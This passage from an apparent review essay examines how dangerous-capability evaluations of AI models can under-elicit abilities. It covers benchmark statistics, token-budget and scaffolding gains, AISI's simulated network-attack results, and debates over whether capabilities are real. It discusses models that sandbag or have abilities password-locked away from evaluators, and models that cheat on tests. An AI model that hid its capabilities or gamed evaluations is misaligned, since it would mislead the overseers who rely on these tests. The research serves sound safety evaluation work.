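Kaur then works out when benchmarks stop being useful. Suppose developers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, and a null result must at least halve the odds that the elevated rate is the true one. A benchmark can meet that standard only if the elevated rate is above about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For anything rarer, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence. A stricter standard would raise this minimum rate, and Kaur would set the standard according to the consequences of a wrong decision. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons risk is this rare, since the rates are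 largely unmeasured.

A rate of one in 72,000 would still produce about 14,000 harmful answers in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such answers before they occur. They estimate the probability that each test query will produce the harmful behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries increases. This let them forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method improves on counting harmful answers because it can measure a query's chance of producing one before it has ever done so. But a forecast based on one kind of query is of little use if an attacker uses another kind.

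### Whose rate it is

Kaur writes that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because it also depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how testers chose their samples. Kaur's two hypotheses concern a "latent safety state" that the procedure may or may not reveal, so the argument is not as instrumentalist as it sounds. Realists can also accept that the rate depends on the procedure, as Voudouris and colleagues already do.

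The strength of the evidence from a failed test depends on how much the test's results differ between dangerous and acceptable models. Suppose a team of experts would get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, a 50% chance that the model is dangerous drops to about 10%. If the experts would also succeed with 85% of acceptable models, their failure lowers the chance only to 40%. A fixed benchmark would need around 4,400 failed prompts to lower it to 10% if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of success on a dangerous model and 0.05% on an acceptable one. These figures are invented, and Kaur warns against applying them as if each prompt in a campaign were a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed.

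Testers need a positive control, a model they know has the capability, to measure how often a procedure succeeds with dangerous models. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedure succeeds on them. Without that figure, nobody can tell how strongly a failure suggests that a new model lacks the capability. The procedure will also succeed less often on a new model that sandbags, because that model will be harder to expose than the control was.

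Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, show how insensitive tests can let models cross a danger threshold unnoticed. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that evaluators judge a model by the most dangerous thing it does in a test. The tests' sensitivity, which can vary along the scale, determines how likely evaluators are to detect danger at each level. With a threshold at 5 and the less sensitive of two sets of tests, evaluators have just under a 10% chance of never noticing that models have crossed the threshold. If testing becomes much less sensitive above 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, the chance exceeds 80%.

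The numbers are illustrative, and the model puts all dangers on a single scale. It also assumes that a test can underestimate the danger but never overestimate it. The question that matters most for inability claims is how to estimate what a system cannot do, and Bova and colleagues leave that for future work.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

In most dangerous fields, evaluators can't count successes at the real task, but they can sometimes count successes at tasks close to it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with very little laboratory experience in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together model the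 steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it, and they don't show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

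Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference could be chance (P = 0.059). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the low completion rates for whole tasks, they also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

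The combined estimate makes an average improvement of more than about 2.6 times unlikely, but it does not rule out a doubling or no effect at all. It is also based on only five tasks, so generalizing from them to a "typical" task depends heavily on the statistical model. A claim about company networks based on five networks would have the same limitation.

The result applies to the models that participants used, which included Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and, from day 28, GPT-5. All of them are now more than a year old. They ran without safety classifiers, so filters don't explain the result. The participants were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in using language models. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues think participants may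 not have used the models as effectively as they could have, although those who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

The laboratory also supplied the equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. A trained biologist, or a novice with better software around the model, might have gained much more or much less. (The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, helped to fund the trial and was consulted on its design, but had no authority over it.)

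### What more trials leave open

A larger trial could fix some of this. If Hong and colleagues had tested several times as many novices with the same models in the same laboratory, their interval would be much narrower. Similarly, a developer that runs 3,000 independent attempts instead of 50 can lower its bound from 5.8% to 0.1%. In both cases, more trials reduce the uncertainty about a rate under one protocol.

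A run of 3,000 failures with one prompt and one set of tools puts no limit on the success rate with a different prompt or different tools, unless the developer has a reason to think that the two rates are related. Kaur's argument for this is that harmful behaviour might occur only on inputs that are extremely rare in the test and very common in use, in which case a test with no harmful output is no evidence of what users will see.

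A developer that can afford 3,000 attempts could use them all on one setup or make 100 attempts with each of 30 setups. If every attempt fails, the first plan gives an upper bound of 0.1% on that setup's success rate, and the second gives a bound of 3% for each setup. Although the 0.1% bound looks far better in a safety report, the second plan is the better choice if the developer's main worry is that an attacker will find better tools or prompts, because it is more likely to find a setup that works.

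## How far results move when elicitation improves

Whether a developer should spread its attempts over 30 setups depends on how much the setup affects the score. Researchers have measured this by keeping a model fixed and changing the prompt, the tools, the token budget or the number of attempts. They have also given models a little extra training, though this produces a different model. Some of these changes barely moved the score. With others, the best model passed more than half the time on a test that every model had previously failed.

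### Prompts, tools and software

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected the early evidence in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They used published results, and no new experiments, to estimate the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement as a new technique gives. They called this factor the compute-equivalent gain. If a model using the technique does as well as one trained with five times the compute but without the technique, the gain is 5.

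Some prompts achieved a lot without any training. Showing a model a few solved examples was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training on one set of language tasks, though less on others. Asking a model to think step by step was worth more than a ninefold increase on many benchmarks, but made each answer about ten times as expensive. (Developers have since trained many models to reason this way unasked, so their scores already include some of that gain.)

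Tools can make up for a large difference in model size. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power as training the smaller model, and teaching the smaller model to use the tools added only about 0.1% to its total.

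Scaffolding and repeated attempts also improved results, but at a higher running cost. One program had a model delegate work to copies of itself and learn from its mistakes. This improved results on a coding test more than a tenfold increase in training would have, but cost about 80 times as much to run. Generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and having a second model pick the best helped more than a 26-fold increase in training would have, at 200 times the running cost.

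Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate. Toolformer and GPT-3 differed in more than their tools, and the figures come from papers that introduced the techniques, whose authors had an incentive to test them on tasks where they worked. The gains could also be very narrow. Training a model on examples of people following instructions improved its instruction following more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but didn't improve its results on many other language benchmarks.

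The cost estimates are more reliable. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million or so to train, 1% would be about $500,000 and 0.01% about $5,000. Far more people can afford $5,000 than $50 million, so a developer can't assume that it will be the one to find the best setup.

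Software still matters for newer models, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same puzzle games illustrate.

### More tokens and more attempts

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave the models far more tokens than usual, condensed earlier work when it grew too long, and allowed up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, they also gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. They counted a task as solved if any answer was right.

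The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
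| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains of nearly 12 points varied by almost that much between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because of the token budget from which the researchers started measuring. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so most of the improvement came before the budget reached its usual upper limit.

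Models can solve many more hacking tasks when they are given larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60. A developer who stopped at 10 million tokens might therefore have reported that a model could not do a task when a few more dollars of testing would have shown that it could.

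Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled, from 10 million to 20 million and again from 20 million to 40 million. Older models gained less from the extra tokens. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software that helped them keep track of long runs.

The token budget also changes estimates of the length of task a model can complete. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks about 40 minutes long. With 50 million, it did so on tasks about four hours long. For the best models, AISI estimates that this length rises from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026.

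Small budgets also make progress look slower, because newer models gain more from large budgets. The Decoder reports that these task lengths double every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

### The 32-step attack

AISI's longest-running example is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The model has to complete 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

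*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* added the first model to finish, and in May the institute published results for a newer checkpoint of the same model.

| Model | Maximum tokens per attempt | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
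|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint, May) | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

The two rows for Opus 4.6 differ only in token budget, and ten times as many tokens took the model about six steps further. The difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens is also about six steps. At 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 got eight steps further than GPT-4o, which is 18 months older. An attacker with Opus 4.6 could therefore get most of the benefit of a year and a half of progress by paying for a longer run.

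The rise from three completions to six came with a changed model and the same token limit, but it could also be luck. Randomly dividing the nine successes between the two sets of ten attempts would give the newer checkpoint six or more 18% of the time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that results in similar tests varied a lot from run to run. AISI's second network, which includes an industrial control system, provides better evidence of a real improvement. The newer checkpoint finished it in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished it before.

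The April checkpoint's failure on that second network shows how a score of zero can mislead. The checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial ones.

Two checkpoints that share a name are easy to confuse. People disagreed over whether Mythos Preview was any better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, attributes some of that disagreement to benchmarks that had used an early checkpoint. A reader who mistook the two checkpoints for one model might think better elicitation caused the gap between their scores.

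Open models lag behind closed ones on this kind of test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, whose weights are public, finished a 32-step corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. Anyone can now fine-tune Kimi K3 or build better software around it, so people will probably get better results from it than one success in ten.

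No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even 3,000 failed attempts capped at 10 million tokens would therefore give no assurance about what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

### Gains that run out and scores that flatter

Larger token budgets don't always improve results. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. Two models also levelled off on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so because it wasn't capable of getting further, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint because it had already completed most of the steps. In April the institute had expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, which may have been too optimistic.

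A curve that levels off is better evidence of inability than a single low score, because the tester has at least tried one way of raising the score. But a limit on the number of moves, or software that loses track of earlier work, can also flatten a curve. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak gains as a result of their own protocol, and different tools might overturn that result.

Generous scoring can also make a model look more capable than it is. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

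The right way to score repeated attempts depends on whether the user can recognise a good answer. Someone breaking into a network knows when an attempt has worked, so it makes sense to count any success. A novice who asks how to rescue a failing cell culture and gets 12 different answers may not know which to follow. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right, but only 9.3 when it did not. A language model marked the exam, so each extra answer gave it another chance to mark a wrong one correct.

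Cheating can inflate scores a lot, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and so can contamination. Better elicitation can make both problems worse. For example, giving a model a web browser may raise its score because the browser helps it do the task, or because the answers have been posted online. Evaluators can find out which by reading the successful runs and trying new questions, but they have less reason to check a high score when they were looking for one.

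### Unlocking hidden abilities

Evaluators normally can't tell how much of an ability they have missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

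In their terms, a model "exhibits" a capability if it does the task well with the prompt it gets, and "possesses" one if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well without supplying the ability itself. The locked models possessed abilities they did not exhibit.

One of these models, based on the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder, wrote programs about as badly as a one-billion-parameter model unless it saw the password. Fine-tuning on a few good solutions brought it close to its performance with the password. On tasks requiring long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

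Training on demonstrations from one subject often also restored performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. Locked models trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, outperformed their teacher but often stayed well below their own unlocked level, however many examples they saw. This is a problem for anyone testing a model that is better than every available teacher. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

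Rewarding correct answers, without any demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such weak performance that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

In later experiments, results depended on the elicitation method. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built models with better-hidden abilities. Prompting recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a coding task. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) found that, on one 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, a more targeted method recovered more with four demonstrations than ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model did with 16. A tester who had tried only ordinary fine-tuning would have underestimated the model and might have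 blamed a shortage of examples.

Too much fine-tuning can also do harm. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating the same examples soon stopped improving models at the trained task, while new examples still made their predictions more accurate. Other abilities got worse. When Qwen3-8B trained on customer-support examples, its score for exact instruction-following fell from 0.73 after two passes through the data to 0.34 after eight. An evaluator who overtrains a model on hacking demonstrations could damage skills it needs for a long attack and mistake the result for an inability.

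Locking a model with a password may also make the elicitation test easier than it would be in practice. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that capabilities may be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms deliberately, for reasons of its own, than from a password-locked one.

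### Revealed or taught

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had the abilities because they had hidden those abilities themselves. When an ordinary model fails a test, receives some training and then passes, the training may have either revealed an existing ability or taught the model a new one.

Scores alone can't show whether training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and that both may improve with more data. They propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs from its training examples.

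Their measure comes from data compression. The better a model predicts the answer to a question, the fewer bits it takes to send that answer to somebody who has the same model. Before each training example, they record how many bits the answer would take, and then subtract the average number that new answers take once training is over. The sum of these differences is the excess description length:

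EDL = Σ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L(θ*)].

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th question and answer, θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on them, ℓ is the number of bits the answer takes, and L(θ*) is the average for the finished model on new questions.

Suppose two models can only guess at a set of yes-or-no questions, so each answer takes one bit to encode. After training, both need just 0.1 bits per answer. If the first model guesses through ten examples and then drops straight to 0.1 bits, it has absorbed 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If the second improves steadily over 10,000 examples, its average excess over 0.1 bits is 0.45 bits, so it has absorbed about 4,500. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first looks much more like a model whose existing ability was revealed, and the second like one that was taught a new ability.

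Even so, nine bits are enough to pick one option out of 512, so they can teach a model something if what it lacks is small enough. If a model could carry out an attack but didn't know which of 512 default passwords a device used, a single example could supply the password. Donoway and colleagues also warn that some early improvement may come from learning the format of the answers, such as replying with one letter instead of a paragraph. The measure also depends on the training method, so a poor method could make a hidden ability look like a new one.

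Evaluators therefore have to compare the amount of training with the size of the ability. If a model can suddenly solve hundreds of different coding problems after seeing four sample programs, it must already have had nearly all of that skill, because four programs can't contain everything it needs to know about programming. Teaching is the more likely explanation if the model needs thousands of examples, improves gradually and gets better only at the kinds of problem it has seen.

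Changing very little of the model is another way to limit what training can teach it. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and co-authors trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters. This closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them can store at most 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text, which seems too little to teach the model a broad new skill.

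Researchers can also leave some facts out of the training and see whether the model learns them anyway. Lu et al. (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, did this with terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do. After 20 passes through the training data, the model's answers had gone from wrong to right on 22 of the 379 excluded terms (5.8%). Most of the improvement was on terms where the original model had shown signs of hidden knowledge, with almost no improvement on the others. Training on related facts seems to have brought out a little of what the model already knew.

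What developers and governments can do about a dangerous ability depends on whether training teaches it or reveals it. If the ability has to be taught, they can make that harder by restricting access to good examples. If the model already has it, a few examples may be enough to bring it out, and Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that those examples needn't come from the dangerous subject.

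## Whether doubt about elicitation commits evaluators to realism

Evaluators who talk about "hidden" or "locked" abilities sound like realists, although most of them have probably never taken a position on what a capability is. A short argument concludes that they are committed to one anyway:

1. Evaluators can reasonably say that a failed test may have under-elicited the model.
2. The statement "this test under-elicited the model" is true or false.
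3. Its truth does not consist in the result of that test.
4. What makes it true is a property of the model.

Therefore, evaluators who take under-elicitation seriously are committed to realism about capabilities.

### Why a failed test sets no ceiling

The best support for the first premise comes from scores that later jumped. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. It comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that asks models to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. New scaffolding from Project Naptime raised this to 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several. The model was the same throughout, so anyone who had taken 5% as its limit would have been badly wrong.

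Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can give only lower bounds on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as possible. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task may look safe, but it might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt. (Even the lower bound assumes that the model passed honestly, since it can also pass by cheating or reciting.)

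*The Singapore Consensus* describes an AI system that consistently explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code, an ability that testers missed and researchers discovered only after the system's release. The document calls for ways of "cheaply inferring the existence of rare or suppressed system capabilities". This wording is realist because it implies that the capabilities exist before anyone elicits them. But the document came out of a conference attended by more than 100 people, who were probably not trying to settle whether realism is true.

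Barnett and Thiergart allow for a limited upper bound. If evaluators are better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities, their failures are evidence that those attackers will fail too. Evaluators may have this advantage if they can fine-tune the model or use a version without refusal training, but they lose it if someone steals the weights. The reasoning also doesn't cover a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator found.

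### Where operationalism breaks down

A strict operationalist would say that GPT-4 Turbo had one capability under the first protocol and another under Naptime, and that both scores were correct. On that view, the claim that the first test under-elicited the model is either false by definition or meaningless. Naptime replaced the first procedure rather than correcting a mistake in it.

The operationalist can't adequately translate "under-elicited" as "another procedure gives a higher number". Students also get higher marks on an easier exam, but that doesn't mean the harder exam under-elicited them. To call the first score too low, an evaluator needs a reason to treat both procedures as measuring the same thing, and a strict operationalist has ruled that out. The remaining option is to reject the first premise and tell evaluators that their worry makes no sense. Few evaluators will accept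 that, because this worry leads people to try better scaffolding.

Refuting operationalism is a modest achievement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard it as extreme and outdated, though Bridgman's early ideas may still be useful.

A different objection is that some statements about what would have happened are neither true nor false. The philosopher Michael Dummett gave the example, reproduced in *Errata to Andrea M. Weisberger, 'Haack on Dummett'*, of a dead man called Jones who never faced danger. One speaker says Jones must have been either brave or not brave, depending on how he would have acted in danger. The other replies that perhaps he was neither.

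Testers can usually run a model again, which is the equivalent of putting Jones in danger. Even if a developer tests a model once with poor scaffolding and then deletes the weights, the case for realism is stronger for the model than for Jones, because the model was a definite list of numbers. Those numbers, the exact input and the random choices used in sampling determine the output, apart from small differences between computers. So there seems to be a fact about what the model would have produced.

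This defence works only if the statement specifies the other test. "The model would have done better" doesn't specify the tools or budget, so on van Fraassen's view it has no truth value until the speaker does. "The model would have exploited more than half of these flaws with Naptime" is specific enough to be true or false. The original score of 5% can't be what makes it true, because the model would have received that score whether or not the statement was true.

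### Under-elicitation as a forecast

An instrumentalist who cares about prediction can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. On this view, "the test under-elicited the model" means that the model will score higher under some other stated protocol. Naptime's results confirmed such a forecast about GPT-4 Turbo without anyone having to find a hidden ability inside the model.

Statisticians have a well-developed version of this position. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) calls it predictivism and quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley: "We should be concentrating not on Greek letters but on the Roman letters". Greek letters usually stand for hidden quantities, such as a model's true success rate θ, and Roman letters for observable results. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe hidden quantities as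 "just a tool in the learning process" that leads from past observations to predictions.

Their main technical support is a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. It concerns someone who thinks that the order of a series of results doesn't matter, so that two failures followed by a success are exactly as likely as a success followed by two failures. Statisticians call such results exchangeable. If the series could go on indefinitely, the probability this person gives to any particular sequence with s successes and f failures has to take the form

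P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ μ(dθ).

The left side is only about results. The right side looks like the reasoning of someone who thinks the model has a fixed but unknown success rate θ and that its attempts are independent. The weights μ express how likely each rate is. De Finetti proved that the two sides are equal for exactly one choice of μ, so a person who has beliefs only about results can always calculate as if there were a hidden rate.

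Schwarz (2025) sketches a proof in *De Finetti's Gambit*. Suppose the model will make N attempts, R of which will succeed. Since the order doesn't matter, watching the first few attempts is like drawing balls from an urn of N balls, R of them white. If N is very large, removing a few balls hardly changes the mix, so each draw has almost the same chance, θ, of being white.

Suppose an evaluator testing an inability claim gives a probability of 1/2 to the first attempt failing, 1/3 to the first two both failing, and in general 1/(n + 1) to the first n all failing. After 20 failures, the probability that the next attempt fails is 1/22 divided by 1/21, or 21/22, so the chance of success is about 4.5%. A second evaluator believes the model has a real success rate and initially considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. This evaluator also arrives at 4.5%, and the two will agree after any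 other set of results.

Schwarz argues that someone who sees hidden rates in this way can even talk like a realist, calling statements about a rate true or false and denying that the rate would change if people's beliefs changed. An instrumentalist can therefore accept the second premise without believing in anything hidden.

Schwarz also suggests that hidden rates seem real because they make beliefs easier to keep track of. Fifty coin tosses have more than a quadrillion possible outcomes (2⁵⁰), too many for anyone to hold a separate belief about each. Someone who thinks in terms of a hidden rate needs only two numbers, and adds 1 to one of them after each toss. Evaluators may find it natural to talk about "ability" for much the same reason.

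An evaluator can use de Finetti's theorem whether or not he was an instrumentalist, which scholars dispute. Berkovitz (2019), in *On de Finetti's instrumental philosophy of probability*, interprets him as one. Costa, in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, thinks he was only denying that probability is an objective property of the world, and attributes the instrumentalist "as-if" version to the statistician David Spiegelhalter.

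The theorem doesn't show that nothing is hidden. Fortini and Petrone give the example of an urn whose contents are fixed but unknown. The urn contains a definite share of white balls, but someone can calculate predictions for the draws without deciding whether it does. That is enough for the instrumentalist at this stage, who is disputing only the claim that doubt about elicitation makes realism unavoidable.

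### When tests and attacks are not alike

To predict what attackers will achieve, an evaluator has to treat the attacks and the tests as one exchangeable series. Suppose 20 tests and 20 attacks produce three successes in total. If all 40 attempts are exchangeable, there is about a 12% chance that all three successes are among the tests, and the same chance that all three are among the attacks. An evaluator who suspects under-elicitation doesn't believe these chances are equal, because they think the successes are more likely to come from the attackers, who may have better tools.

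An evaluator who doubts the elicitation therefore can't make the assumption that the theorem requires. They can still use a single hidden rate to summarise either the tests or the attacks, but not to infer one from the other.

De Finetti used a weaker assumption for such cases, which Fortini and Petrone call partial exchangeability. He imagined tossing two coins that look almost alike. We can learn something about one coin from tosses of the other, but less directly than from its own tosses. The same applies when different people toss the same coin, or when the temperature and air pressure change. Each type of trial has its own hidden rate, and what a person can infer about one type from another depends on how they think the rates are related.

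Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that attacks have the same success rate as the tests, and a 50% chance that the two rates are unrelated. Before testing, the evaluator considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for each rate. After 20 failed tests, the chance that the first attack succeeds is half of 4.5% plus half of 50%, or about 27%. After 3,000 failed tests, it is still about 25%, even though the success rate in the tests is then probably below about 0.1%. More tests can't lower it below 25%, because the failures are equally likely whether or not the two rates are related.

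Instrumentalists can look for evidence about the relationship. Fortini and Petrone describe a treatment that several hospitals are testing. If the hospitals use different doses, a statistician can assume that similar doses have similar effects. Token budgets are a bit like doses, so results at 10 million and 50 million tokens are some evidence about results at 100 million. Evaluators can also check how much earlier models improved with better scaffolding. But if an attacker invents a method unlike any before it, evaluators have only indirect evidence about it, and their forecast depends heavily on their prior beliefs.

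Realists have a reason to expect test results and attack results to be related, since the same weights produce both. But they can't infer from this how close the relationship is, because GPT-4 Turbo scored both 5% and 71% with the same weights. So realists also need extra assumptions to predict the results of an attack.

Schwarz worries that people with different assumptions can disagree about hidden quantities after seeing the same results. In his example, one scientist thinks radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds and another thinks 42 years. A developer and a critic could likewise see the same 20 failures and disagree about whether attackers will fail. Bayesian statisticians usually answer that such people will come to agree once they share enough evidence. Here, that evidence would be a record of real attacks.

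### What makes a forecast true

Before anyone wrote Naptime, there was presumably already a fact about how well GPT-4 Turbo would do with it. No test result could have made it a fact, because no result existed yet, and none ever would have if nobody had written Naptime.

The philosopher C. B. Martin held that when a statement is true, something makes it true (Heil 2000, *Truth Making and Entailment*). A tree in the courtyard, for example, makes it true that there is one. Gilbert Ryle had argued that a description can be true of an object without anything about the object making it true. On his view, calling a glass fragile permits people to infer that it will break if they drop it, but doesn't report a further fact about the glass. David Armstrong used Martin's principle against Ryle's account of the mind, which treated beliefs as dispositions like fragility (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,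 *Truthmaker Theory*).

Ryle's view has the strange consequence that two glasses could be exactly alike until someone dropped them, yet it could be true all along that only one would break. Similarly, two models could have identical weights, yet one would succeed with Naptime and the other would fail with the same inputs and random choices. In that case, most people would look for a difference between the computers running them.

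An instrumentalist can consistently care only about whether a forecast is reliable, and not about what makes it true. But this leaves the reliability unexplained. Forecasts about Naptime work for some models and would presumably fail for GPT-2. Saying that the forecasts just turn out that way gives little help to someone deciding whether to trust one for a new model.

But Martin's principle doesn't show that the basis is in the model. Heil notes that even the statement about the tree could be true because of ideas that God had put in people's minds, and GPT-4 Turbo's score rose partly because of Naptime. Evaluators can better locate the model's contribution by keeping the scaffolding fixed and changing the model. If the results change by more than chance can explain, the models must differ in some way that affects them. The fourth premise should therefore say that what makes the statement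 true includes a property of the model.

This property could be just the complete list of weights, and the model might use a different part of the network to exploit each flaw. The argument therefore supports only dispositional realism. Causal realism requires evidence that one inner state causes successes in different tests, and three cases might seem to provide it.

### "Any feasible elicitation"

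Suppose a developer claims that a model can't do something "under any feasible elicitation". This might have been true of GPT-4 Turbo and the harder buffer overflow tasks until somebody wrote Naptime, which made it false without changing the model's weights. Whether a method is feasible depends on what resources people have and what they have invented, so the developer's claim is partly about those people.

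Fixing a budget and a date would make the claim definite, but both realists and instrumentalists would still have to judge methods that nobody has tried.

Sometimes evaluators have good reason to rule out every elicitation method at once. If a long, random password has never appeared in a model's training data or prompts, no wording will make the model produce it except by extraordinary luck. Evaluators can be confident of this without running a test, because every method would require information about the password that the model lacks.

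If a developer could identify a missing ingredient of that kind for hacking, it would have a much stronger inability claim than any number of failed tests could provide. Causal realism would make this more likely, because it would be easier to find that a single inner state is missing than that a hundred separate skills are. A safety team might therefore hope that causal realism is true, but this is not evidence for it.

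### Recovery after a little training

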